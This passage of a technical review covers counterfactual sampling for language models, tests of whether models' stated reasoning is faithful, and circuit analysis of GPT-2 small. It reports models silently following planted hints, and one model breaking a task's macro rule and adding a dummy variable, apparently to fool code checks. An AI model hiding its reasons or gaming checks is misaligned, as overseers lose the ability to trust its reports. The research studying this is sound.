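The case for choosing Gumbel noise over other mechanisms is weaker than the mathematics around it. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that it is the only option if a sampler chooses among more than two tokens by adding independent noise from one distribution to fixed scores and taking the largest. They take that form from Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice and describe their reliance on it as an appeal to precedent. Inverse transform sampling, the first program in the list above, does not have this form. With a large vocabulary, its counterfactuals depend on the order in which it lists the tokens, which is arbitrary. This is a good reason to avoid it, but mechanisms other than Gumbel noise are also counterfactually stable and give different answers.

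### Side effects of editing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues used recovered noise to test whether changes to a model affect only what they target. They used MEMIT, which edits a fact by making a small change to the weights, to change the Louvre's location to Rome in GPT2-XL and, in a separate edit, koalas' habitat to New Zealand. They also tested steering, which alters activations while the model runs, to change how GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8B write about gender and to make LLaMA3-8B more truthful. Finally, they compared LLaMA3-8B with its instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow instructions.

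For each pair of models, the original model continued 500 sentence openings from Wikipedia by up to 25 tokens. The openings were random, so few were related to the edits, and a precise edit should have left nearly all the continuations unchanged. The researchers measured the edit distance between each text and its counterfactual, which is the share of the text that must change to turn one into the other. MEMIT was the most precise technique, with a distance of 10–15%. In one case, the koala edit changed an unrelated species' location from south-eastern Mexico to south-eastern Switzerland.

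Reusing the noise helps here because an edit that left every probability unchanged would give a distance of exactly zero, whereas two fresh runs of the unedited model would already differ. The distance is still a poor measure of how much the edit changed the model's probabilities, because one different token can change everything after it. In the five random examples printed for each MEMIT edit, four texts were identical to the originals and the fifth diverged. Comparing the two models' token probabilities directly would also reveal side effects, without any assumption about the sampler.

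A second test used 75 sentences in which GPT2-XL had mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too. One original sentence said Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in 1308, while its counterfactual said a Pope Hadrian established it in 1108.

The 45.4% probably overstates how often the edit fails. Three of the 13 prompts already contained the word "Paris". In the other cases, the model had written "Paris" itself, so the recovered noise makes that token more likely to appear again. A fresh run of the edited model would probably write "Paris" less often.

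### Running the model again

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that none of this machinery is needed to define a counterfactual. Running a model on another prompt shows what it might have written, and repeated runs show the whole counterfactual distribution.

He replaces the functions of a structural causal model with probabilities. In a nondeterministic causal model, each variable has a probability distribution for every combination of values its direct causes can take. Observing an outcome shows what the actual combination led to on this occasion, so that outcome becomes certain for that combination, and the probabilities for all other combinations stay the same.

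The direct causes of each token are the whole prompt and all the tokens before it. If even one word of the prompt changes, every generated token has a combination of causes that did not occur in the original run, so nothing from that run carries over. The counterfactual probability of a text $y^*$ on prompt $x^*$ is therefore the ordinary probability $p(y^*\mid x^*)$. In the two-token example, A has a probability of 0.5 under the first change and 0.7 under the second, whatever the model wrote in the original run. Beckers notes that this result relies on each token depending on everything before it. In a process where each state depends only on the last one, a changed history can return to a state that occurred in the original run, and the observed outcome would then carry over.

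The proof is correct, but it relies heavily on the rule that an observation is informative only about the causes that actually occurred. That rule gives some odd results in other cases. Suppose someone declines to bet on a coin toss, and the coin lands heads. Most people would agree that a bet on heads would have won, because the bet does not affect the coin. A nondeterministic causal model can give this answer only if it treats the coin as a separate variable that the bet does not affect. The random number generator in a computer running a language model is similar to the coin, since the prompt usually does not affect it.

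Beckers considers this literal reading and rejects it as too sensitive to irrelevant details. If a program seeds its random number generator with the time, what it would have written on another prompt depends on whether it ran on Tuesday or Wednesday. He finds it more natural to treat sampling as ideal chance, as computer scientists usually do when they define what a randomised program means.

He also objects that the Gumbel method is not literal either, because it replaces the sampler that the program used. This is a strong objection to recovered noise. If a program used inverse transform sampling, the noise recovered by Ravfogel and colleagues' method describes a different program with the same probabilities. The objection is weaker against Chatzi and colleagues, whose program samples with Gumbel noise and saves it, so replaying the noise gives exactly what the run would have produced under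 a different prompt.

The Gumbel method also assumes more than stability. Beckers gives an example with three outcomes whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, in which the middle one occurs. If a change makes these probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6, shared noise gives the first and third outcomes probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Stability doesn't require this shift from 0.4 and 0.6.

For those who want stability, he proposes a simpler method: run the model on the new prompt and keep only outputs that stability allows. This has a problem of its own, which the two-token example brings out:

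| Method | A survives if its probability falls to 0.5 | A survives if its probability rises to 0.7 | Overall share of A in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Gumbel noise | 5/6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Running again | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Running again with Beckers's stability filter | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |

The last column averages over what the model might have written on the original prompt. With the filter, a run that wrote A (60% of runs) always keeps it, and a run that wrote B (40%) switches to A with probability 0.7. The filtered output is therefore A with probability $0.6+0.4\times0.7=0.88$, although the model writes A only 70% of the time on the new prompt. The filtered outputs may still be useful as edited text, but they cannot all match what the model would have written.

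### What each reading is good for

Many questions about a prompt's influence don't require choosing between these readings. Reusing the original run's noise and rerunning with fresh noise give the same distribution of outputs on the new prompt when averaged over many original runs. The average effect of changing the prompt is therefore the same under both readings, and they differ only for individual runs.

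Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct generate census records for 114 fictional people. The men and women had the same median income. When the researchers changed each person's sex and reused the sampling noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Rerunning the model with fresh noise could also have revealed a shift in average income, but the claim about most individuals depends on reusing the noise.

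Beckers argues that a bias towards similar outputs is harmful for explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that makes a large difference to the output, and this bias makes such changes harder to find. That is true, but rerunning has the opposite fault of making irrelevant changes look important. In one of his examples, there are 1,000 equally likely outputs and the input has no effect on their probabilities. When the input changes, stability requires the output to stay the same, while rerunning gives a different output 99.9% of the time. Beckers uses this example to show how strong an assumption stability is, but for explanation the stable answer seems better, because the input made no difference.

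The two-token example shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Two independent runs on the original prompt disagree 48% of the time. If the new prompt lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.5, independent runs on the old and new prompts disagree 50% of the time, which is barely more. With shared noise, two runs on the original prompt never disagree, and runs on the old and new prompts disagree 10% of the time, exactly the change in probability. Someone who relies on rerunning should therefore compare many outputs from each prompt, instead of comparing new outputs with the single one they want to explain. Rerunning also works on any model that people can query, including commercial models whose providers do not disclose the logits or noise.

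Other uses require the new text to stay close to the original. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) generates improved versions of students' essays this way, so that students can see what to change. It recovers the noise that would have led a language model to write the student's essay, and multiplies it by an adjustable factor when the model writes the new version. On one set of essays, the system scored 0.48 for similarity and 0.40 for matching the intended grade, while the best score from three other methods was 0.33 on each measure. Part of the improvement comes from extra training on graded essays. The factor is useful for controlling revisions, but any value other than 1 also changes the model's probabilities, so the result is no longer a counterfactual in the causal sense.

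Sharing noise between tokens can also preserve a token whose meaning has changed. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a text game in which a model sees a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In a second scene the animal is a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Shared noise makes "2" more likely in the second scene, even though the first choice was cautious. They instead classify each action by its meaning, such as cautious or brave, and carry over the noise behind that classification rather than the noise behind the token. Averaged over the noise, this method still matches the model's ordinary behaviour in the new scene, so it gives another answer consistent with the model's probabilities. The user chooses the categories.

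The case for keeping the randomness fixed is strongest when some of it comes from outside the model. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies a model that configures a simulated mobile network from an operator's written request. To estimate the outcome of a different request, the researchers reuse the model's noise and infer the network's hidden conditions from its measured performance. Their estimates of data speeds had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running everything again. They define the correct answer as the outcome with the same random seed, so the result cannot show that Beckers is wrong about the model's own sampling. For the network, however, this definition is hard to dispute, because signal conditions and phone positions do not depend on what the operator typed.

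## Reasons the model gives in words

Asking a model why it gave an answer takes one query, while measuring causes by rerunning it on altered prompts takes many. The reply usually reads as a causal claim, such as "I preferred this job candidate because of her experience." Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Both explanations and chains of thought can be wrong about what produced the answer, and researchers have developed several ways to check them.

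### Another run of the same model

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these texts are not explanations. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model predicts the explanation one token at a time, exactly as it produced the output, without looking up the weights, training data or activations behind that output. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the process it seems to describe. He gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes.

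The argument shows that an explanation need not match the computation, but Sarkar also concludes that it cannot match, which is too strong. When a standard language model writes $E$, its attention heads read activations from earlier positions in the text, including those where it computed $O$. Some information about the process is therefore available, whether or not the model uses it. An explanation could also be right without such information, if the model has learned to predict its own behaviour as an outside observer would.

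Some self-explanations are easy to check. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models rewrite a text to change their own prediction about it, and the researchers then run each model on its rewrite. The share of rewrites that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. A successful rewrite shows that the whole edit was enough to change the prediction, but not which of the edited words mattered.

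Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, unlike an explanation written afterwards, because the reasoning is part of the prefix from which the model generates the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this influence by cutting reasoning short and inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Even when the reasoning affects the answer, it may leave out what led the model to reason that way.

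### Planting a hint

To find such omissions, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option it did not choose. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these features changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six types of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer key hidden in metadata and leaked code from a grading program. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*.

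Young applied the same six types of hint to 12 models with openly available weights, on 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they recognise internally. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the answer will usually miss the hint's role.

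By late 2025, Anthropic's reports on new Claude models described these tests as no longer informative because the models rarely followed the hints. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication run by an automated research system from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. All 30 models it covers, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, still followed some incorrect hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed hints relatively often and rarely mentioned the hints, but their developer publishes only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit some mentions.

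All 30 models disclosed their use of incorrect hints more often than their use of correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is due to chance. Correct hints appear only on questions that the model first got wrong, and a model may get such a question right on a second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15% of the time without any hint. If it switched to the correct option on 45 of 100 such questions, roughly 15 of those switches would have happened anyway, so in a third of the cases counted as unfaithful, the model could have had no hint use to disclose. When the researchers excluded every question that a model got right at least once in five further attempts without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points.

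Faithfulness rates also depend on which model judges the reasoning. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* found a much higher rate for DeepSeek-R1 than Chen and colleagues had reported. With the older Claude 3 Opus, the rate was close to theirs. In one case, R1 worked through a question of contract law, noted that the metadata gave B as the answer and wrote that it should "align with that". Claude 3 Opus counted this as relying on the hint, while Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the legal analysis would have led to B anyway. Both judges had to infer from the text alone whether the hint caused the answer. Deleting the remark about the metadata and having R1 continue from there many times could answer that question better.

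Most of these tests put the hint in the user's message, but models that work as agents also pick up information from emails, files and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, planted information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, in 5,000 prompts. The cue came either in the user's message or through a tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. They then measured how often an answer matched the preference and how often the reasoning behind a matching answer stated a decision to tailor it:

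$$\text{unstated adoption}=\text{match rate}\times(1-\text{share of matches with a stated decision})$$

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, with drops of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling models that a system would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

Some of the matches may be coincidences. Gema and colleagues count only cases where the model commits to a stance with the cue but not without it. But each scenario appears with two opposite preferences, so a model that picked a side for other reasons could match the cue up to half the time. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched, and the rate was lowest for raw material from tools. The drop in stated decisions could therefore come partly from cases where the cue had no influence.

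Passing a planted-hint test is also limited evidence that an explanation is complete. The researchers know about one cause because they added it, and reasoning that mentions this cause may omit all the others.

### Editing what is already in the question

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whether parts of a question cause the model's answer. In the opening example, GPT-3.5 compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Across 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the candidate who was now a woman 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

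They measure the causal effect of a concept $C$ in question $x$ by comparing the model's answers before and after an edit, averaged over the set $V'$ of alternative values:

$$CE(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{c'\in V'}\sum_{y}P(y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\log\frac{P(y\mid x_{c\to c'})}{P(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x_{c\to c'}$ is the question with the concept's value changed from $c$ to $c'$, and $y$ runs over the possible answers. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the gender swap, the raw frequencies give $0.70\log\frac{0.70}{0.26}+0.30\log\frac{0.30}{0.74}\approx0.42$. The second quantity is the share of explanations in which the model credits the concept with influencing its answer, which is 0 for gender. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two quantities across all its concepts.

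Because this estimand compares whole distributions of answers, it avoids the dispute over what a single sampled run would have produced. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and writes versions that remove or replace each one.
2. The model under study answers every version 50 times, with explanations.
3. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records which concepts they credit.
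4. A statistical model estimates the effects for all questions together, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which man is incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this could not be determined, and the GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The wealth information had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but GPT-4o never gave it as a reason in its explanations. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training. That is plausible, but the edit shows only that the information mattered, not why.

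The scores don't measure how harmful a model's omissions are. GPT-3.5 had the highest score, but its explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

On 30 medical exam questions the scores were lower, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. One question describes a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but it never appeared as a reason in Claude's explanations. Her vital signs always did, although their effect was only 0.07.

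These numbers are fairly uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5's score on the bias questions runs from 0.42 to 1.00, and it does not account for the mistakes GPT-4o sometimes made when editing questions. If an edit changes more than it should, the method assigns the extra effect to the wrong concept. Correlation is also a poor measure when no concept matters much. Claude's effects on the bake sale question were 0.03 for all three concepts, so its explanations had almost nothing to match, yet it scored 0.45.

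*When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they’re lying?*, an account of the work by MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), notes that the method can also underestimate the effects of related concepts. If a medical question mentions both a pregnancy and a positive pregnancy test, removing either one leaves the other, so both could appear to have no effect. An explanation that correctly credits the pregnancy would then lose points. This is another case of overdetermination, and Matton and colleagues suggest editing several concepts at once to address it.

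### Benchmarks with known effects

The edits could also explain a model directly, without the model stating its reasons. To test such methods, researchers need texts for which they know the correct effects. *LIBERTy* creates these texts from a structural causal model. In its dataset of personal statements by job applicants, for example, gender influences education and work experience. GPT-4o turns each set of concept values into a text, following a fixed template and fictional persona. To create a counterfactual, a program changes one concept, recomputes everything that depends on it and has GPT-4o write the text again. The reference effect is the difference between the explained model's predictions on the two texts.

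This effect differs from the one Matton and colleagues estimate. Their edit changes gender and keeps everything else the same, while an intervention on gender in *LIBERTy* also changes work experience. If a model uses experience but not gender, gender has no effect under the first definition but can have a large one under the second. Both are legitimate causal quantities, but the first is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a model used gender.

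*LIBERTy* compares explanation methods by how often they correctly order the effects of two changes, with 1 as a perfect score. Having a language model edit the text scored 0.49, about as good as guessing. The best method, which scored 0.74, searches existing texts for the most similar one with the desired value of the concept, using a small network trained on the task to judge similarity. On CEBaB, an older benchmark of restaurant reviews edited by people, edits by language models had done better than this kind of matching. *LIBERTy* suggests that language models are good at imitating human edits, which helps only when human edits define the right answer.

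Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, try to recover a graph of the concepts that lead to a model's classification, because the effects of single concepts do not describe how concepts combine. The model first labels a set of texts and proposes concepts that distinguish the labels, such as sensitivity to light in descriptions of illness. For each text, it records which diagnoses each concept supports. It then rewrites the text in a chain of small steps, each meant to change one concept. A program keeps a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did. A causal discovery algorithm then infers arrows between concepts from patterns in the enlarged dataset.

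Nobody knows the correct graph, so the researchers tested whether a concept's direct causes in the graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do. On average, they did in every setting. For Gemini 2 Flash's diagnoses, the direct causes were 67% accurate and the alternatives 61%. The comparison somewhat favors the direct causes, because the alternatives include sets with fewer concepts, which would usually predict less well. But in most settings, the direct causes ranked among the three best sets.

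The test measures prediction, so it supports the graph only as a description of associations. A deeper problem is that the concept values come from separate prompts in which the model annotates the text, and the model may never compute them in the run that produces the label. The method therefore still relies on the model's reports, as Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger test would change a concept while holding fixed the concepts that the graph treats as its causes, then check whether the label responds as the graph predicts.

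### Training models to explain themselves

If self-explanations are unreliable by default, training might improve them, but a model can learn to match a poor target. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution scores to rank which prompt tokens influenced a model's answer and which influenced its explanation, then trains the model to prefer explanations for which the two rankings agree. The agreement improved and carried over to new subject areas, but not to other attribution methods, so the model had learned to match one method's estimand. The comparison also ignores what the explanation states, so a sentence that denies a word's influence could score well as long as that word influenced the sentence.

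Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train models to report the results of experiments on a network. They keep the network they want to explain, the target, unchanged and train a copy of it or another model as the explainer. There are three tasks:

- The explainer receives a direction in the target's activations and describes the inputs that activate it. The correct answers are existing labels for features from a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.
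- It predicts the effect of activation patching on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of". The correct answer is what the target actually outputs after the swap.
- It predicts whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question changes the target's answer, and to what. The correct answer again comes from running the target.

The last two tasks have causal ground truth, since each answer records the result of an intervention. This table gives the percentage of predictions that were exactly right when the target was Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

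| Explainer | Effect of patching | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Training made the larger difference, but the trained copy of Qwen3-8B also beat Llama on both tasks. Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access, though it need not involve anything like introspection. A copy of Qwen3-8B can work out what the original would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, while Llama has to learn from examples how Qwen3-8B tends to answer.

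The results for feature descriptions also suggest that the explaining model's similarity to the target matters more than whether the two are the same model. A language model judged how well the descriptions matched the labels. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of it scored 76 out of 100, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64 at first, and 74 after the researchers trained a layer to convert the target's activations into a form closer to the 70B model's own.

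What these explainers write does track the target model's computation, which supports Sarkar's critics on one point. But there is no guarantee beyond the measured accuracy, which applies to prompts like those in the tests. For example, the hint experiment used only one bare format, such as "Hint: A" at the end of a question. Li and colleagues recommend checking explanations by direct experiment when the stakes are high.

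### Translating activations into text

Related tools produce text from the activations of a model while the model works on something else. SelfIE, an early example, inserts an activation into the model's input and prompts the model to describe it. Some newer tools use a model trained to write these descriptions.

*claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, describes an example from Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. While writing a script, the model used macros against the rules of the task and added a variable, `No_macro_used=True`, that did nothing. Its written reasoning did not mention any deception, but Anthropic's activation verbalizer, which turns activations into sentences, produced the phrase "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

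If the description is right, the tool revealed a reason that the model's own words left out. But the description is also text from a language model, and a plausible account of a suspicious script is easy to write. Researchers usually test such descriptions by checking whether they predict when an activation pattern appears. On this measure, the explainer that Li and colleagues trained reached a correlation of about 0.50 on ordinary activations, compared with 0.43 for SelfIE at its best setting. These correlations are evidence only of association, because a description can predict when a pattern appears even if the pattern has no effect on what the model does next.

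A causal test would intervene on the activation. In the macro example, researchers could remove the part that the tool translates as an intent to mislead, run the model again many times and count how often the useless variable still appears. They would need to compare the result with equally large changes to unrelated parts of the activation, since any large enough change might alter the script. Li and colleagues' patching task is a limited version of this test, in which the explainer reads an activation and predicts what inserting it will do. The explainer's 64% accuracy is for short factual sentences, where inserting the activation changes one word.

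## The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Researchers who study circuits routinely change activations and measure the output, which is the test that translated activations still need. The most studied case is a small task in GPT-2 small, a language model with about 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how this model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the expected next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

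They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average was 3.56. A difference between logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so at this value "Mary" is about $e^{3.56}\approx35$ times as probable as "John". The model gave the correct name the higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences.

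### Attention heads and two kinds of patching

GPT-2 small keeps a list of numbers at each token position, and each of its 12 layers adds to those numbers. A layer contains 12 attention heads and a block called an MLP, which works on each position separately. An attention head computes a query at the current position, compares it with a key at every earlier position, and copies information (the value) mainly from the positions that match best.

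To apply activation patching to this task, researchers run the model on the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so the sentence has no single right answer. They then put one head's output from this run into a run on the original sentence and let all later components recompute. The change in the logit difference is the head's total effect, including any changes the swap causes in later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the effect along one route, from a head $h$ to a receiver $r$, which can be an input to a later head or the final output.

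1. Run both sentences and store all activations.
2. Run the original sentence with $h$ set to its value from the other sentence and every other head frozen at its original value. The MLPs recompute.
3. Save the value that $r$ would receive in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more with only $r$ set to the saved value, and let everything after $r$ recompute.

### Working back from the answer

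Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Path patching from each head to the output identified three heads in layers 9 and 10 that strongly favoured the correct name. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed the internal state for a name through each head's weights. The name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

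They then patched paths into the queries of these three heads and found four earlier heads that steer them away from "John". Repeating the procedure led back to heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Look from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
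| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by looking from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Look from the last word to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Look at "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Together, the heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that is left.

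The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment on the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). Wang and colleagues thought that these heads pass on two signals, the repeated name and its position. They built sentences that reversed or randomised each signal and patched the heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. Reversing only the position signal moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing both moved it to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". A simple sum describes all six combinations, with an average error of 7% of the original score:

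$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,p+0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. The name signal $t$ uses the same values, plus 0 for a random name. A change that makes the model favor the other answer by a predictable amount is much stronger evidence than one that only lowers a score, since almost any sufficiently damaging change can do that.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John again instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples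 without the circuit.

### Faithful, complete, minimal

To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The average logit difference is $F(C)$ for the circuit $C$ run this way and $F(M)$ for the full model. They judged the circuit by three criteria.

Faithfulness requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score. This is evidence that the 26 heads are sufficient when the other heads' outputs are replaced by their averages and all the MLPs are left intact. The model can no longer do the task if every MLP after the first layer is removed, and the circuit does not explain what those MLPs contribute.

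Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike under damage. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. If a model had two parallel mechanisms and a circuit contained only one, removing that mechanism would disable the circuit but not the model. The gap was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. When they searched for the worst set, though, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. The circuit is therefore missing something that matters once certain heads are gone.

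Minimality requires every head to affect the score after some other set of heads has been removed. Each head changed the score by at least 1% of the score's original value. This test is lenient because the researchers could choose a different set for each head.

Faithfulness alone does not show that a circuit is complete. A cruder circuit, with only 13 of the 26 heads and no backup or negative heads, had a gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. But removing heads at random revealed its incompleteness much more easily than the full circuit's.

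### Backup heads and what "necessary" means

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name. The negative heads also reduced the logit difference less, and one of them began to increase it.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of the mechanism. The backup heads, which come after the name movers, attend less to a name the name movers have already copied, while the negative heads attend more to it. Removing the name movers reverses both effects.

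The backup heads mostly become active only after the name movers are knocked out, whereas the lamp's two switches are both on from the start. This explains why the path patching and knockout results seem to conflict. Path patching freezes the backup heads, so it shows a large drop when the name movers lose their information. In the knockout experiment, the backup heads could respond, and they compensated for most of the loss.

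Both results are correct, since the name movers carry the answer to the output in an undisturbed run, but the model can answer correctly without them. A claim that a component is necessary is incomplete unless it specifies what the rest of the network may do after that component is removed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) list assumptions that researchers should state. One is that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, but on this task it does.

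Such compensation also occurs in other tasks and models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a model is recalling facts, removing one attention layer makes another increase its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed single heads from Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, and measured the effect on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the removal, but removing a head usually still had a small effect.

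### One circuit, many scores

Researchers often report patching results as the share of the model's behaviour that they recovered. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study network internals, measure recovery from the score of a model with every component ablated. If the ablations use activations from a corrupted prompt, this is simply the score on that prompt:

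$$\text{recovery}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on a clean prompt and −1 on a corrupted one, and running only the circuit gives 2. Recovery is $(2+1)/(4+1)=60\%$. Wang and colleagues' percentage divides by the clean score alone, which would give $2/4=50\%$. If the circuit had scored 5, recovery would be 120%, which is possible because the circuit can leave out components that lower the full model's score. Recovery is unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. With a clean score of 0.1, a corrupted score of 0 and a circuit score of 0.5, recovery is 500%, although the circuit and the model differ by only 0.4.

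Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and changed how they tested it. They varied whether to ablate whole heads or the connections between them, whether to replace activations with averages or with those from one other prompt, and whether to treat token positions separately. These choices moved the faithfulness score from below 0% to above 100%. The median was well above 100% when they ablated connections at specific positions, the method that best fits the claimed circuit. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and averaging the results also gave a much higher figure than averaging first and then dividing.

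Miller and colleagues favour the view that each ablation defines a different task, which is a better reading than that the scores are meaningless. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences share, including the fact that a name should come next. Setting activations to zero removes that too, so a circuit that passes this test must also contain whatever makes the model produce a name.

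They demonstrate the point on a tiny network compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only token positions. This connection belongs in the circuit if researchers ablate with zeros, but not if they patch from another prompt, because the positions are the same in both prompts. In earlier work, three automated discovery methods appeared to miss parts of the true circuit. All three recovered it perfectly once the same ablation was used to define the true circuit and to search for it.

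The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which heads seem important. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), the four induction heads contribute to this task almost entirely through interactions with other components. Wang and colleagues' corrupted prompts reveal this contribution because they use three unrelated names, so no name repeats. With these prompts, one of the induction heads ranks second. If the corruption instead replaced tokens symmetrically, all four would fall outside the top 26 heads.

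### Testing sufficiency and necessity against chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: after someone removes the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to those of the full model.
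- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path.

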